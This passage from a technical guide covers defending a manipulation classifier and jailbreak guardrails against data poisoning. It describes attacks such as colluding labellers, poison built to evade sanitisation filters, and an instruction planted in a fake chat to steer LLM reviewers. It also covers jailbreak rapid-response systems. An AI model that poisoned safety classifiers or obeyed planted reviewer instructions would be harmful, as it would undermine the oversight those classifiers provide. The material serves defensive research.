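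Changing a few words doesn't hide a gold question, because similar texts have similar fingerprints. The operator would need about 1,100 gold questions for each to appear no more often than an ordinary excerpt, and staff would need about 56 hours to check them at three minutes each. The operator would save staff time by using ordinary excerpts that staff have already reviewed and retiring each after a few uses.

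In Checco and colleagues' experiment, people who used the extension spent more time on flagged questions but didn't neglect the rest, so their work improved overall. These paid workers had no reason to sabotage the results, but a rival would use the flags to decide when to lie.

For the chat-excerpt form, the gold set should include harmless and manipulative excerpts about many products, especially small and new ones. Better still, the operator can replace product names with a neutral placeholder before labelling, so that labellers can't favour or punish a product they can't identify. A rival who wrote an excerpt could still recognise it, but random assignment makes them unlikely to receive many of their own.

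### When most labellers may be dishonest

If more than half the labellers are dishonest, no analysis of their votes alone can reliably find the truth. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar explain in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) that an attacker can create fake raters who behave exactly like the honest ones, except that they apply the honest ratings to the wrong items. Both groups are equally consistent, so nothing in the data shows which is honest.

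The operator can identify the honest raters with a small number of its own ratings. Honest raters roughly agree with one another, so they should form one large cluster. If they make up at least a fifth of all raters, there can be at most five separate clusters that large. The operator rates some randomly chosen items and keeps the cluster that best agrees with its ratings.

Steinhardt and colleagues proved that the work required from the operator doesn't grow with the size of the dataset. If *α* is the share of reliable raters, *β* the share of items the operator wants to select and *ε* the acceptable loss of quality, the two requirements are proportional to

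ratings from each rater: 1 / (*β* × *α*³ × *ε*⁴)

ratings by the operator: ln(1 / (*α* × *β* × *ε*)) / (*β* × *ε*²)

With *α* = 0.5, *β* = 0.5 and *ε* = 0.1, the formulas give about 740 ratings by the operator and 160,000 by each rater, ignoring constant factors. The researchers say the second number is probably higher than necessary. So the theorem is a good argument for keeping some trusted labels, but not a practical method.

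The guarantee also covers only average quality. A cluster of attackers who lie about only one product would agree with the operator on almost every randomly chosen item, so the operator might well keep the cluster. To protect a small product, staff would have to rate some excerpts about that product themselves.

### Scoring labellers against one another

When an operator has few known answers, it can score labellers by comparing them with their peers. This is called peer prediction, and it aims to make honesty the best strategy for anyone who expects others to be honest. Simply rewarding agreement doesn't work, because labellers could all answer "harmless" without reading anything. One better rule is

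score = agreement on the same item − agreement on different items

People who always answer "harmless" agree 100% of the time in both cases and score 0.

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) includes an error table for 18 people who judged whether chemical compounds were suitable to synthesise. About 61% of the compounds belonged to one class, which the labellers recognised 90.5% of the time. They recognised the other class 71.7% of the time. At these rates, two honest labellers would agree on the same compound 74% of the time, and their answers on two different compounds would match by chance 55% of the time. Their score is the difference between the two, about 0.18.

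Colluders can beat that score without examining the items. Suppose they all mark an excerpt "manipulative" whenever it has an even number of words. Two colluders always agree on the same excerpt and agree on different excerpts about half the time, so they score 0.50. A colluder gains nothing when the peer is honest, but if the operator picks peers at random, colluders earn more on average than honest labellers once they make up about 27% of the pool.

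A rival wants influence over one product, not a high score, so they don't need this trick. They can answer honestly about everything else and their score will barely drop. Peer prediction therefore helps against lazy labelling but adds little protection against a targeted attack.

### When honest people disagree

All these methods assume that each item has one correct label. This assumption is reasonable for malware, but much less so for manipulation. One person may see an assistant's warning that "most people regret waiting" as pressure, while another sees it as ordinary sales talk. The methods can then rate honest labellers as unreliable because they disagree, and an attacker can pass off deliberately false labels as differences of opinion.

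The next table shows how much, assuming that five labellers vote on each excerpt, honest labellers vote independently and the attackers always vote "manipulative". The 5% and 40% are illustrative.

| Honest labellers who would call it manipulative | Majority says "manipulative" with no attackers | With one attacker | With two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (clearly harmless) | 0.1% | 1.4% | 14% |
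| 40% (disputed) | 32% | 52% | 78% |

One attacker almost never changes the result on clearly harmless excerpts, but raises the share of disputed excerpts labelled "manipulative" from about a third to more than half. The attacker is also hard to identify, since 40% of honest people would have voted the same way on a disputed excerpt. Someone who votes "manipulative" on 20 disputed excerpts in a row about one product would still stand out, but 20 accounts that each cast one such vote would not.

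Models that account for item difficulty may make this worse. They penalize labellers less for errors on hard items, which is where a rival would choose to lie.

In *Personalized Models Resistant to Malicious Attacks for Human-centered Trusted AI*, Ferdinan and Kocoń trained a classifier to predict how each labeller would respond, rather than merging the votes into one label. They used GoEmotions, a public collection of about 58,000 Reddit comments in which 82 people had labelled the emotions. They simulated an attack by changing labels to "negative" on comments containing certain common words, such as "guy" and "government".

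In one experiment, half the labellers were malicious and falsified up to half of their labels. The researchers measured how much of the variation in honest people's labels each classifier explained. This fell from 24.9% to 13.6% for an ordinary classifier, but only from 28.2% to 26.7% for a personalised classifier, which used the identity of each labeller. The advantage was smaller in a second experiment, which also included comments without the chosen words. In that experiment, the personalised classifiers did not do statistically significantly better than the ordinary one until 40% of the labellers were malicious.

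The tests also measured only predictions for labellers whom the researchers knew to be honest. The operator of a public form doesn't know whose opinion to predict. It could train the classifier to predict the views of a few trusted staff, with the public labels as extra evidence. That seems promising, but this experiment didn't test it.

A simpler remedy is to ask narrower questions. Labellers may disagree about whether a conversation is manipulative but agree on whether the assistant invented a deadline, claimed to be hurt or refused to let the user end the conversation. The operator can then decide which combinations of these behaviours count as manipulation. This makes false votes harder to pass off as opinions, although a narrow list of questions will miss new tactics.

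The operator can leave excerpts that remain disputed out of training or label them with the share of votes, such as 0.4 instead of 0 or 1. Vote shares limit the effect of a close result, but they are a bad choice for clear cases. If 5% of honest labellers would call an excerpt manipulative, one attacker among five labellers who votes "manipulative" raises the average share from 5% to 24%, while the majority verdict hardly ever changes. The majority verdict is therefore better when nearly all labellers agree, and vote shares or exclusion are better when they don't.

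### Language models as labellers

Language models can label thousands of excerpts in an hour, and boredom or a motive to favour a rival won't distort their labels. But models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, and the Dawid and Skene method would treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy, as it does with colluding labellers.

Suppose three models are each right 90% of the time and two staff members are each right 95% of the time. The models have a combined weight of 6.59 and the staff 5.89, so the models' label is used whenever all three disagree with both staff members. That would be reasonable if the models' errors were independent. If the models all make the same mistakes, the operator should count them as a single labeller with a weight of 2.20.

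*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method to combine labels from two language models, assumed that they erred independently, and set the starting values from 400 human labels. Human labels are essential when there are only two labellers. Even with two possible labels, the method has to estimate five numbers: the share of items in one class and two error rates for each labeller. The votes provide only three independent figures, because the shares of the four possible pairs of votes must add up to 100%. Many different error tables therefore fit the votes equally well, and the human labels help determine which one the operator gets.

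Checking models against one another has a similar weakness. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) treats automated evaluators as labellers who may be biased or hostile, and adjusts each one's weight according to how far its scores deviate. If most evaluators share an error, this method could reduce the influence of the one that is right.

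Language models may also follow instructions in the text they are judging, a weakness human labellers mostly lack. A rival can end a fake chat with a sentence telling automated reviewers to record it as manipulative. A person would find that sentence suspicious, but a model might follow it. The operator can't delete every instruction, because real chats are full of users' instructions to their assistants.

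The operator can reduce the risk by clearly marking each excerpt as material to be judged and accepting only a label from a fixed list as output. It should have the model label each excerpt separately, so that an instruction hidden in one can't affect the labels of others. It can also include gold questions that contain such instructions and measure how often the model follows them. It should send a person any excerpt that mentions reviewing, labelling or training.

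A more serious problem is that attackers can test excerpts before submitting them. In the earlier backdoor example, a rival had to submit about 12,500 manipulative excerpts to get 250 of them labelled "harmless". But if the operator uses a publicly available model that has the same error rate, the rival can run that model privately on 12,500 excerpts and submit only the 250 it mislabels. Limits on submissions are much less effective against an attacker who can do this.

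Rehearsal works less well if the rival doesn't know the operator's model or the instructions it uses, so the operator should keep both private and change them occasionally. Staff should also relabel a random sample. If they reread 5% of all excerpts, they will see about 12 of the 250 false ones, probably enough to notice a pattern. With only 20 false excerpts, they have a 64% chance of seeing at least one, and a single mistake looks like an accident. For a small product, staff would do better to read every public excerpt that names it, which may be only a few dozen.

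## Screen submissions before training on them

Careful labelling doesn't remove the manipulative dialogues that a rival wrote to name a competitor's product, because they are labelled correctly. To find them, an operator has to compare submissions with one another and measure how they would change the classifier. Many screening methods look for unusual examples. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out that these methods depend on poisoned examples being far from clean ones, and that attackers can make poisoned examples that are close to clean ones.

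### Remove copies and read what arrives together

The easiest check is for near-duplicates. One common method breaks each text into overlapping runs of five words, then divides the number of runs the two texts share by the number of distinct runs across the two. A hundred-word excerpt contains 96 runs. If a rival changes one word in the middle, the similarity is still 0.90, but changing every tenth word lowers it to 0.35. A cut-off of 0.8 would catch the one-word edit but miss the heavier one.

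Removing copies can undo much of an attack that reuses one text with small changes. If the rival's 20 false excerpts about the small product are all light edits of one chat, keeping only one lowers the product's word score from 0.79 to 0.21. Honest users also send copies, such as when many people paste the same widely shared conversation, so it makes sense to keep one and record the number of copies.

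A language model can rewrite a chat so that no five-word sequence from the original remains. To find such rewrites, the operator can use another model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and then group texts whose embeddings are close. Reports from honest people who encounter the same new tactic will also form a group, because they describe similar conversations, so staff should read these groups instead of deleting them. Twenty excerpts that share a tactic may well be honest, but staff should be suspicious if the excerpts also share a product, an order of events and an unusually tidy layout.

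Arrival dates help most with small products. Suppose honest users normally mention the small product in one submission a month. If the rival spreads 20 false excerpts over five months, the monthly count rises to about five, which would happen by chance only about once in 270 months. For a product with 40 honest mentions a month, four extra would be within normal variation. An operator who watches 500 small products this way would still get about two false alerts a month by chance, and a bad software update can also cause a surge of honest submissions.

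### Test whether a submission makes the classifier worse

Nelson and colleagues proposed measuring the harm directly. Their defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each new message as follows:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from the existing mail.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one.
3. Compare how many validation messages each filter gets wrong.
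4. Repeat with five random draws, and reject the message if it does significant harm on average.

The screening test uses tiny training sets because a single message has no measurable effect on a filter trained on 10,000. One trial covered seven kinds of dictionary attack, which stuffs spam with thousands of ordinary words. Every attack email caused the filter to misjudge, on average, at least 6.8 more of the roughly 25 good messages it was tested on, while ordinary spam caused at most 4.4 more errors. A cut-off between those figures caught all the attack emails and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam emails.

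The result is promising, but the test was small. Zero errors in 120 messages is consistent with a true error rate of about 2.5%, and the researchers could see the gap before choosing a cut-off. They also drew the comparison messages from the existing mail. An operator should use trusted examples instead, because poisoned messages that got in earlier could help later ones pass.

RONI failed against focused attacks, which aim at one future email, because the validation messages didn't resemble that email and the harm didn't show up. An operator of the chat-excerpt form can partly fix this, because a rival's excerpt usually has to contain the name it attacks. Software can list the names in a submission, insert each into 50 trusted harmless excerpts, and check whether training on the submission makes the classifier flag more of them. But an honest report about the same product would raise the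 name's score just as much, so the test can show that a name needs protection but can't show that the sender is lying. The sensible response is to replace the name with a placeholder and keep the excerpt.

Nelson and colleagues also tried resetting the filter's thresholds after an attack, since a dictionary attack raises the scores of spam and good mail together. They trained on half the data and used the scores of the other half to choose new thresholds. The filter then marked no good mail as spam, but it marked almost all the spam as "unsure", even when attack emails made up only 1% of the mail. New thresholds wouldn't help the small product, because the attack raises the scores only of conversations about that product.

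### Test whole groups

Twenty false excerpts may do visible harm together even if each one does very little. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that uses provenance to group examples by source, such as a device or an account. The method trains the classifier with and without each group and discards the group if the classifier does better on a trusted set without it. This takes one extra training run per group instead of at least one per example.

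They also designed a version for operators who have no trusted set. It puts half of each group's examples in a training set and half in an evaluation set, then removes the group from both before judging it. In a small simulation, removing a poisoned source only from training lowered measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the source's false examples were still in the evaluation set and now counted as mistakes. Removing it from both sets raised accuracy from 82% to 93%.

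In their main experiment, ten honest devices and two dishonest ones supplied the data, and the attack reduced accuracy by about 20%. Given enough trusted examples, the group test recovered nearly all of that loss, while an improved version of RONI recovered little. But in one test with 10% of the devices compromised, the group test lowered accuracy to 83.4%, compared with 85.8% with no defence. The method discards a group if accuracy improves even slightly without it, so it can discard honest groups by chance. An operator should require a clear improvement before discarding a group. In another test, the method stopped helping once half the devices were compromised.

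Baracaldo and colleagues assumed that sources act independently and that each is entirely honest or entirely dishonest. Neither assumption suits a public form. One rival can spread 20 false excerpts across 20 accounts, so that each account's group contains only one, and a weekly credential batch mixes false excerpts with honest ones. Grouping the chat-excerpt submissions by the product they name would work better, with each group's effect measured on trusted harmless excerpts containing that name. All 20 false excerpts would then fall into one group.

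### Look for outliers inside the network

A neural network turns each excerpt into a long list of numbers, called activations, before classifying it. Poisoned excerpts that look ordinary to a reader may have unusual activations, because the network has learned to use the feature they share. Two well-known methods check for unusual activations after a trial round of training.

The spectral signature method gives each excerpt the score

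((*a* − *m*) · *v*)²

where *a* is the excerpt's activations, *m* is the average for all excerpts with the same label, and *v* is the direction in which that class varies most. The operator removes the excerpts with the highest scores. This works if the poison is the main source of variation. If the manipulative class varies mostly by subject, the highest scores may go to honest excerpts about a rare subject.

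*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) proposed sorting the activations into groups instead. A typical version reduces each example's activations to ten numbers, splits every class into two groups and treats the smaller group as suspect. However, the algorithm always produces two groups, even from clean data, so *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) flags the smaller one only if it contains at most 35% of the class. With 20 false excerpts among 5,020, the split would probably follow an ordinary difference, such as that between sales chats and personal ones.

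Both methods originally did well on images with a visible patch as the trigger, but later tests on other kinds of data were discouraging. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) tested them on a classifier of spoken commands:

| Method | Poisoned recordings removed | Clean recordings removed | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 4% | 24% | 99.3% |
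| Spectral signatures | 70% | 43% | 99.5% |

Removing 70% of the poison made no practical difference because the remaining 30% was enough.

Attacks without an explicit trigger are even harder to detect. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025), spectral signatures achieved an F1 score of at most 0.34. F1 combines the share of poison found with the share of flagged examples that are poison, and a perfect score is 1. The best result came when 20% of the data was poisoned, and detection generally worsened as that percentage fell. A rival's 20 excerpts would make up 0.4% of their class.

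NIST (2025) adds that both methods failed against Severi and colleagues' attacks on malware classifiers, which used correctly labelled samples. It also describes a trade-off in which an attacker who controls a smaller share of the data is harder to detect but may also achieve less. This trade-off does little to protect the small product, since so few excerpts are enough to damage it.

Newer filters examine how each example would change the model. *GradSentry* (2026), designed for language models, calculates how training on each example would change the model's output layer, then removes examples whose changes are spread unusually evenly over many directions. Like the older methods, it targets backdoors, and a false excerpt about a real product may not produce the same pattern.

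### Attackers who know about the filter

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks to get past filters. They tested five filters, each of which discarded the most unusual 5% of each class by a different measure: distance from the class average, distance from that average along the line joining the two classes, distance from the nearest neighbours, poor fit to a first model, or inconsistency with the data's main patterns. With 3% poisoned data, the attacks still raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24%, and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

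The researchers evaded some filters by placing poisoned examples close together. A filter that measures the distance to an example's five nearest neighbours won't flag an example surrounded by near-copies of itself, even if the whole cluster is far from the honest data. Clustering also makes a model more likely to fit the poison, since fitting one example fits them all. It works less well against filters based on class averages, because poison that makes up 3% of the data can't move an average far. For those filters, the researchers calculated how far they could move an example before the filter would remove it, then looked for the most damaging positions within that limit.

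They also proved that, for two common kinds of linear classifier, an attacker needs only two distinct poisoned examples, one per class, repeated as often as necessary. Removing exact copies wouldn't stop this attack, because the attacker can add small random changes to each copy. A near-duplicate check with a generous cut-off would make the attack harder. An outlier filter and a duplicate check complement each other, because poison that passes both can't be too far from the honest data or too close to other poison.

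The attackers in these experiments had the big advantage of knowing the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. The classifiers were all linear, and the poisoned "emails" were lists of word counts that might not correspond to any readable text, so a person might have spotted them at once. One of the attacks had almost no effect on a set of handwritten 1s and 7s. The older attacks tested, which were designed without filters in mind, all failed, so simple filters are worth running against careless attackers. But a rival's submissions can look normal without any of this mathematics if they are readable, truly manipulative dialogues.

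### Limit what each example can change

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes some defences that clean the data before training and others that change the training itself. One of the latter ignores the examples the model fits worst. This helps against wrong labels, but Koh and colleagues found that attackers could construct poison that the model fits well. They also found that stronger regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme settings in the model, sometimes made the model more vulnerable.

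Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit. It adds random noise during training so that adding or removing one example can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most *e*^*ε*, where the operator chooses *ε*. For *k* examples the limit is

*e*^(*kε*)

Suppose a classifier trained on clean data would flag a particular harmless chat 1% of the time. With *ε* = 0.1, 20 false excerpts could raise that to at most 7.4%. With *ε* = 1, the limit exceeds 100% and rules nothing out. NIST warns that such models may be less accurate and that operators often use large values of *ε*. If the operator rewrites each submission as 20 variants, each variant counts as a separate example unless the noise covers all 20 together.

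### Train many models and let them vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit the damage from false examples without trying to identify them. They divide the training data into separate parts, train one model on each, and use the majority verdict. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based on that example alone, so a new example can change only one model.

Suppose 200 models judge a chat, and 130 call it harmless and 70 manipulative. If one false example turns a model, the vote becomes 129 to 71, so each example narrows the gap by at most two. The number of added or removed examples that can't change the verdict is

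(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

rounded down. Here it is 30, if the operator resolves ties in favour of "harmless", or 29 otherwise. Editing an existing example counts as two changes, because the edited version may move to a different part, so the verdict is safe against only 15 edits. The guarantee also requires training to be exactly repeatable. Levine and Feizi sorted the examples and fixed the random numbers to ensure that the same data always produced the same model.

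*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the vote also protects against backdoors, provided the trigger has no effect without poisoned training data. The guarantee applies to each verdict separately, so it can cover a conversation about a small product, which a guarantee of average accuracy can't. If all 200 models classify a chat as harmless, a rival needs about 100 false excerpts to change the verdict, and possibly more, since one excerpt won't always change a model's vote. With five submissions per 50-cent credential, 100 excerpts would cost only $10, compared with $2 for the 20 that could taint the product's name in a single word-counting classifier.

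This method lowers accuracy because each model learns from so little data. Levine and Feizi measured accuracy on three image datasets. The last column shows how many training images could be added or removed with half the test images still guaranteed a correct verdict.

| Images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
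| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| Everyday objects and animals | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| Everyday objects and animals | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 36% | 56% | 4 |

The method withstood hundreds of changes with little loss of accuracy on digits, which are easy to learn. On harder images, adding models reduced both accuracy and protection, because weak models rarely agree by a wide margin. Judging manipulation is probably closer in difficulty to the harder images. If the chat operator split its 10,000 excerpts among 200 models, each would train on only 50.

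The operator could lose less accuracy from splitting the data by starting from a language model that already handles conversation well and needs few examples. The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that with the most data-efficient learner, this kind of voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection. The operator could also train every model on the whole trusted set and divide only the public submissions. The guarantee still holds because outsiders can't alter the trusted set.

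Levine and Feizi tested a variant that supports sharing safe data. It assumes that an attacker can change labels but not images, so every model can learn from all the images without their labels. On the everyday images, 250 models reached 90% accuracy instead of 56%, and half the verdicts withstood 124 changed labels. An operator could use this variant when it gathers the excerpts itself but relies on outside labellers. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) instead reuses each example in several models, in a fixed pattern, to strengthen the guarantee.

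Besides reducing accuracy, this method requires the operator to run 200 models on every conversation. The vote also suppresses rare information, whether it is true or false. If the public sends 20 honest reports of a new kind of manipulation, at most 20 of the 200 models will learn from them, and the majority may continue to miss it. Staff can get around this by checking the reports and adding their own examples of the tactic to the trusted set, which every model trains on.

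### Divide the data by sender

The operator can also assign examples to models by sender, so that everything from one account goes to the same model. The guarantee then depends on the number of dishonest senders instead of the number of dishonest submissions. In the 130-to-70 case, 30 dishonest senders couldn't change the verdict even if each submitted a thousand excerpts. This is a big improvement if accounts are hard to obtain, but a rival with 31 accounts could exceed the guarantee's limit by sending just one excerpt from each. At 50 cents per credential, those accounts would cost $15.50.

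Dividing by sender also requires the operator to recognise when two submissions came from the same person, which single-use anonymous tokens prevent. The operator could divide by date of arrival instead. If each day's submissions went to one model, a rival who sent everything on the same day could poison only that model. But filling 200 models would take 200 days, and a rival could poison more than one by spreading the excerpts over several days.

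Another option is to divide excerpts by the first product each one names. All the false excerpts a rival sent about one product would then reach the same model, unless the rival named a different product first in each. Levine and Feizi did not test this division. Under any rule, all variants of a submission must go to the same model. Otherwise, one false excerpt rewritten 20 times could corrupt up to 20 models.

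### Use a trusted set in three ways

The group test and the name check both need a trusted set as a standard for measuring harm when they filter submissions. An operator can also use a trusted set to limit the influence of public data and to supply all the harmless examples.

To limit influence, the operator gives the trusted set a fixed share of the weight in training, such as 80%. Public submissions then share the other 20%, whether there are a hundred of them or a million. If *w* is the public share of the weight in the manipulative class, and *g* is the share of harmless excerpts that contain a word, a flood of submissions can't raise the word's score above

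*w* / (*w* + *g*)

if none of the trusted manipulative excerpts contain the word. For a word in 10% of harmless excerpts, a public share of 20% gives a ceiling of 0.67. For the small product, which appears in 0.1% of them, the ceiling is 0.995, and even a public share of 1% allows 0.91. Fixed weighting is therefore a good defence against a flood that targets common words, but it doesn't replace the limit on mentions of each name.

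If all the harmless examples come from the trusted set, outsiders can't plant a trigger in that class. But if most of the manipulative examples come from the public, the classifier may learn to distinguish public excerpts from those collected by staff. It could then treat typing errors, pasted menu text or the length of an excerpt as signs of manipulation. To prevent this, the operator should put all excerpts into the same format and include plenty of manipulative examples gathered by staff. The operator can check for the problem by testing the classifier on harmless chats pasted in the way the public pastes them.

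### How large and how fresh it should be

In Baracaldo and colleagues' main experiment, which had 1,000 training examples, the group test needed at least 120 trusted examples to do better than no defence, and its filtering was close to perfect with 280. In a second experiment, on pictures of the digits 4 and 0, 90 trusted examples helped greatly and 150 worked about as well as a larger set. These were simple tasks, one with only two features per example, and the attacks aimed to reduce overall accuracy. A few hundred trusted excerpts are therefore a minimum for detecting broad damage to a chat classifier, and far too few to protect every product.

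To protect one product, the operator needs enough harmless excerpts that mention it. If the classifier flags none of *n* such excerpts, the operator can be 95% confident that its false alarm rate on similar ones is below *p* when

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

For a rate of 5%, *n* is 59, and for 1% it is 299. Collecting 59 excerpts for each of 500 products would require 29,500 excerpts in total. The operator can avoid most of that work by writing 59 harmless conversations that suit many products and inserting each product's name in turn. This would show whether the classifier now flags a product's name, but not whether it flags a subject that only one product's users discuss.

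How recent the trusted set must be depends on how fast the products change, and experiments with fixed datasets can't determine that. The trusted set has no harmless examples from products launched after the operator built it. Updates can also change an assistant's style. If the manipulative excerpts come from this month's version and the harmless ones from last year's, the classifier may learn to treat the new style as manipulative. So the harmless excerpts should come from the same months and versions as the public submissions. Before each retraining, the operator can list the products and versions that appear in the submissions and fill any gaps in the trusted set.

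The operator should divide the trusted set into separate parts for screening, training and final testing. Submissions pass the screen because they did no harm on the screening examples, so a final test on the same examples would overstate the classifier's performance. The operator should not add screened public submissions to the trusted set, because a false excerpt that passed once would then be used to judge the next batch. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* proposes protecting training data with cryptographic checks instead of detecting poison statistically. Such checks can stop an intruder from altering the trusted set unnoticed, but they would not catch a false excerpt submitted through the form, because its record would be valid.

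### Poison that looks like honest data

NIST calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against" and cites an impossibility result by Jagielski and colleagues for attacks on subgroups. It also cites research showing that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without assuming something about the attack. The chat-excerpt form has the same problem. Twenty manipulative dialogues that name one product could come from a rival or from 20 people who used a manipulative product, and the text may be the same in both cases. Only outside evidence, such as a record that the conversations took place, can show which it is. Vassilev also warned, in Nextgov's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025), of theoretical limits on how strong current mitigations can be, including data sanitisation.

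In recent work on language models, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) also found that training data can pass screening and still do harm (*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*). *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports an attack that survived data-level defences even when the defender knew how it worked.

NIST notes that most defences against backdoors were designed for image classifiers and fixed triggers, so their results may not carry over to a chat classifier. *ToxScreen* (2026), a set of tests for detecting poisoned language models, includes a task closer to a chat classifier's, in which a backdoored model has to label harmful instructions "safe" or "unsafe" in one word. An operator who builds a safety classifier from a language model could use that task to compare detection methods before relying on one. To measure how well the methods protect a small product from false alarms,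 which that task doesn't cover, the operator can reuse the test with invented products and count how many of the false excerpts pass each screen.

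## Decide how much of the retraining to automate

Screening takes time, and developers have little of it when they defend AI systems against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a system to give harmful help it would normally refuse. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rapid Response* that attackers publicly broke some of the best defences within hours of their release. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find ways around any defence that works today.

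Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which 339 people got past earlier versions of its classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four got past them on all eight, after an average of about 50 hours' work. But once somebody publishes a method that took 50 hours to find, others can copy it in minutes. Anthropic therefore also relies on quick repairs, and expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available for no more than about one day in five to ten.

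### How Rapid Response multiplies a report

Peng and colleagues proposed repairing classifiers in three steps:

1. The developer discovers a jailbreak that got past the classifier, for example by checking the model's answers afterwards.
2. A language model summarises the jailbreak's strategy and writes variants that apply it to other harmful requests.
3. The developer retrains the classifier on the jailbreak, its variants and a set of harmless queries.

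They tested this on six jailbreak techniques, with 1,000 attempts to write variants for each. After retraining on one example of each technique and its variants, the classifier cut the success rate of those techniques by a factor of more than 240. It also cut the success rate of modified versions that were not used in retraining by a factor of more than 15. Refusals of harmless queries rose only slightly, but the test may understate the increase because the harmless queries used for retraining and for testing both came from WildChat.

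Much of the benefit of retraining came from the variants. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the single example of each technique, repeated many times, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time on average. With the full number of variants, the success rate was about 1.3%. The training sets were the same size, so this improvement came from the variety of the examples.

A false report is amplified in the same way. If one false report were the only example of a supposedly new technique, its 1,000 variants would make up nearly 17% of a 6,000-example training set. Rapid Response is most useful when the developer has seen only one example, which is also when that example has the most influence.

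### What AI companies have disclosed

Huang and colleagues describe Anthropic's safeguards as using Rapid Response in production. Anthropic wrote more cautiously that it "can use" the method on reported jailbreaks. It doesn't say in its report that retraining starts automatically, or that anonymous public reports feed into it. The sources it lists include a programme that pays $1,500 to $26,000 for jailbreaks that work on many questions, contractors who watch forums and black markets, and monitoring of its own traffic. If jailbreaks found through monitoring go into training, an attacker could skip the submission form, use a doctored jailbreak and wait for Anthropic to notice it.

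Anthropic tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from people it had invited to attack its classifiers. Training on variants of the earlier half reduced the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, but releasing it could take days. The false positive rate on a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, although nobody had tried to poison the data. Anthropic thought adding harmless examples of advanced biology would probably correct this.

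OpenAI uses a "rapid response loop" to protect the agent in its Atlas web browser from prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the agent reads, such as a web page. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI considers prompt injections unlikely ever to be fully solved. ITPro reports that OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find new injections, then trains the agent to resist them. The update OpenAI announced in December 2025 responded to attacks its own system had found. Outsiders would find it much harder to plant examples in such a loop than in one that learns from reports.

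### Guardrails that update themselves

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the whole process with a small classifier that retrains itself whenever a prompt looks unlike its training data. It reached its best performance on a new type of jailbreak after a median of two updates, each on a single prompt, and kept an F1 score of about 85% on ordinary prompts.

They don't describe any step in which a person or another model checks that an unusual prompt is actually harmful. In their simulation, every prompt used for an update was a real jailbreak, but their published results imply that the detector also flagged about 3.5% of ordinary prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 were a new kind of jailbreak, about 97% of flagged prompts would be ordinary. Someone could also deliberately send harmless but strange prompts that name a product.

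*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) avoids retraining. It compares each prompt with a library of known jailbreaks and attack strategies, and updates the library "without human intervention". Every week or month, it searches for public jailbreak datasets and chooses among them partly by popularity. It also saves any jailbreak that the check on prompts missed but the check on the model's answers caught. When it started with an empty library, its detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 attacks. An operator can delete a bad library entry more easily than retrain a classifier, but popularity is weak evidence of a dataset's quality when people can inflate download counts as they inflate votes.

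Sangfor, a Chinese security company, kept people in the process. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how its guardrail went from version v0, released in March 2026, to v6. Each of the six updates dealt with a new threat, such as harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese or requests for help with gambling. An update works like this:

1. Staff confirm the threat, describe it and supply at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours.
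2. Language models write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless.
3. Software checks each example's format and label, then checks the batch as a whole.
4. The system trains a new version from the original base model, using the examples kept from every round so far.
5. It releases the new version only if its F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and falls by no more than five points on any earlier one. After two failures, staff take over.

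The process took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 for the manual process it replaced. It handled 14 of 15 new threats in its first two months. The exception was an attack in a language that the models generating the examples were weak in.

| System | What starts an update | Checks before it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveGuard | A prompt that looks unusual | None described |
| GuardrailAgent | A scheduled search, or a jailbreak caught only in the answer | A dataset's popularity, or the check on answers |
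| Sangfor | Staff confirm a new threat | Checks on labels, the batch and the new version |

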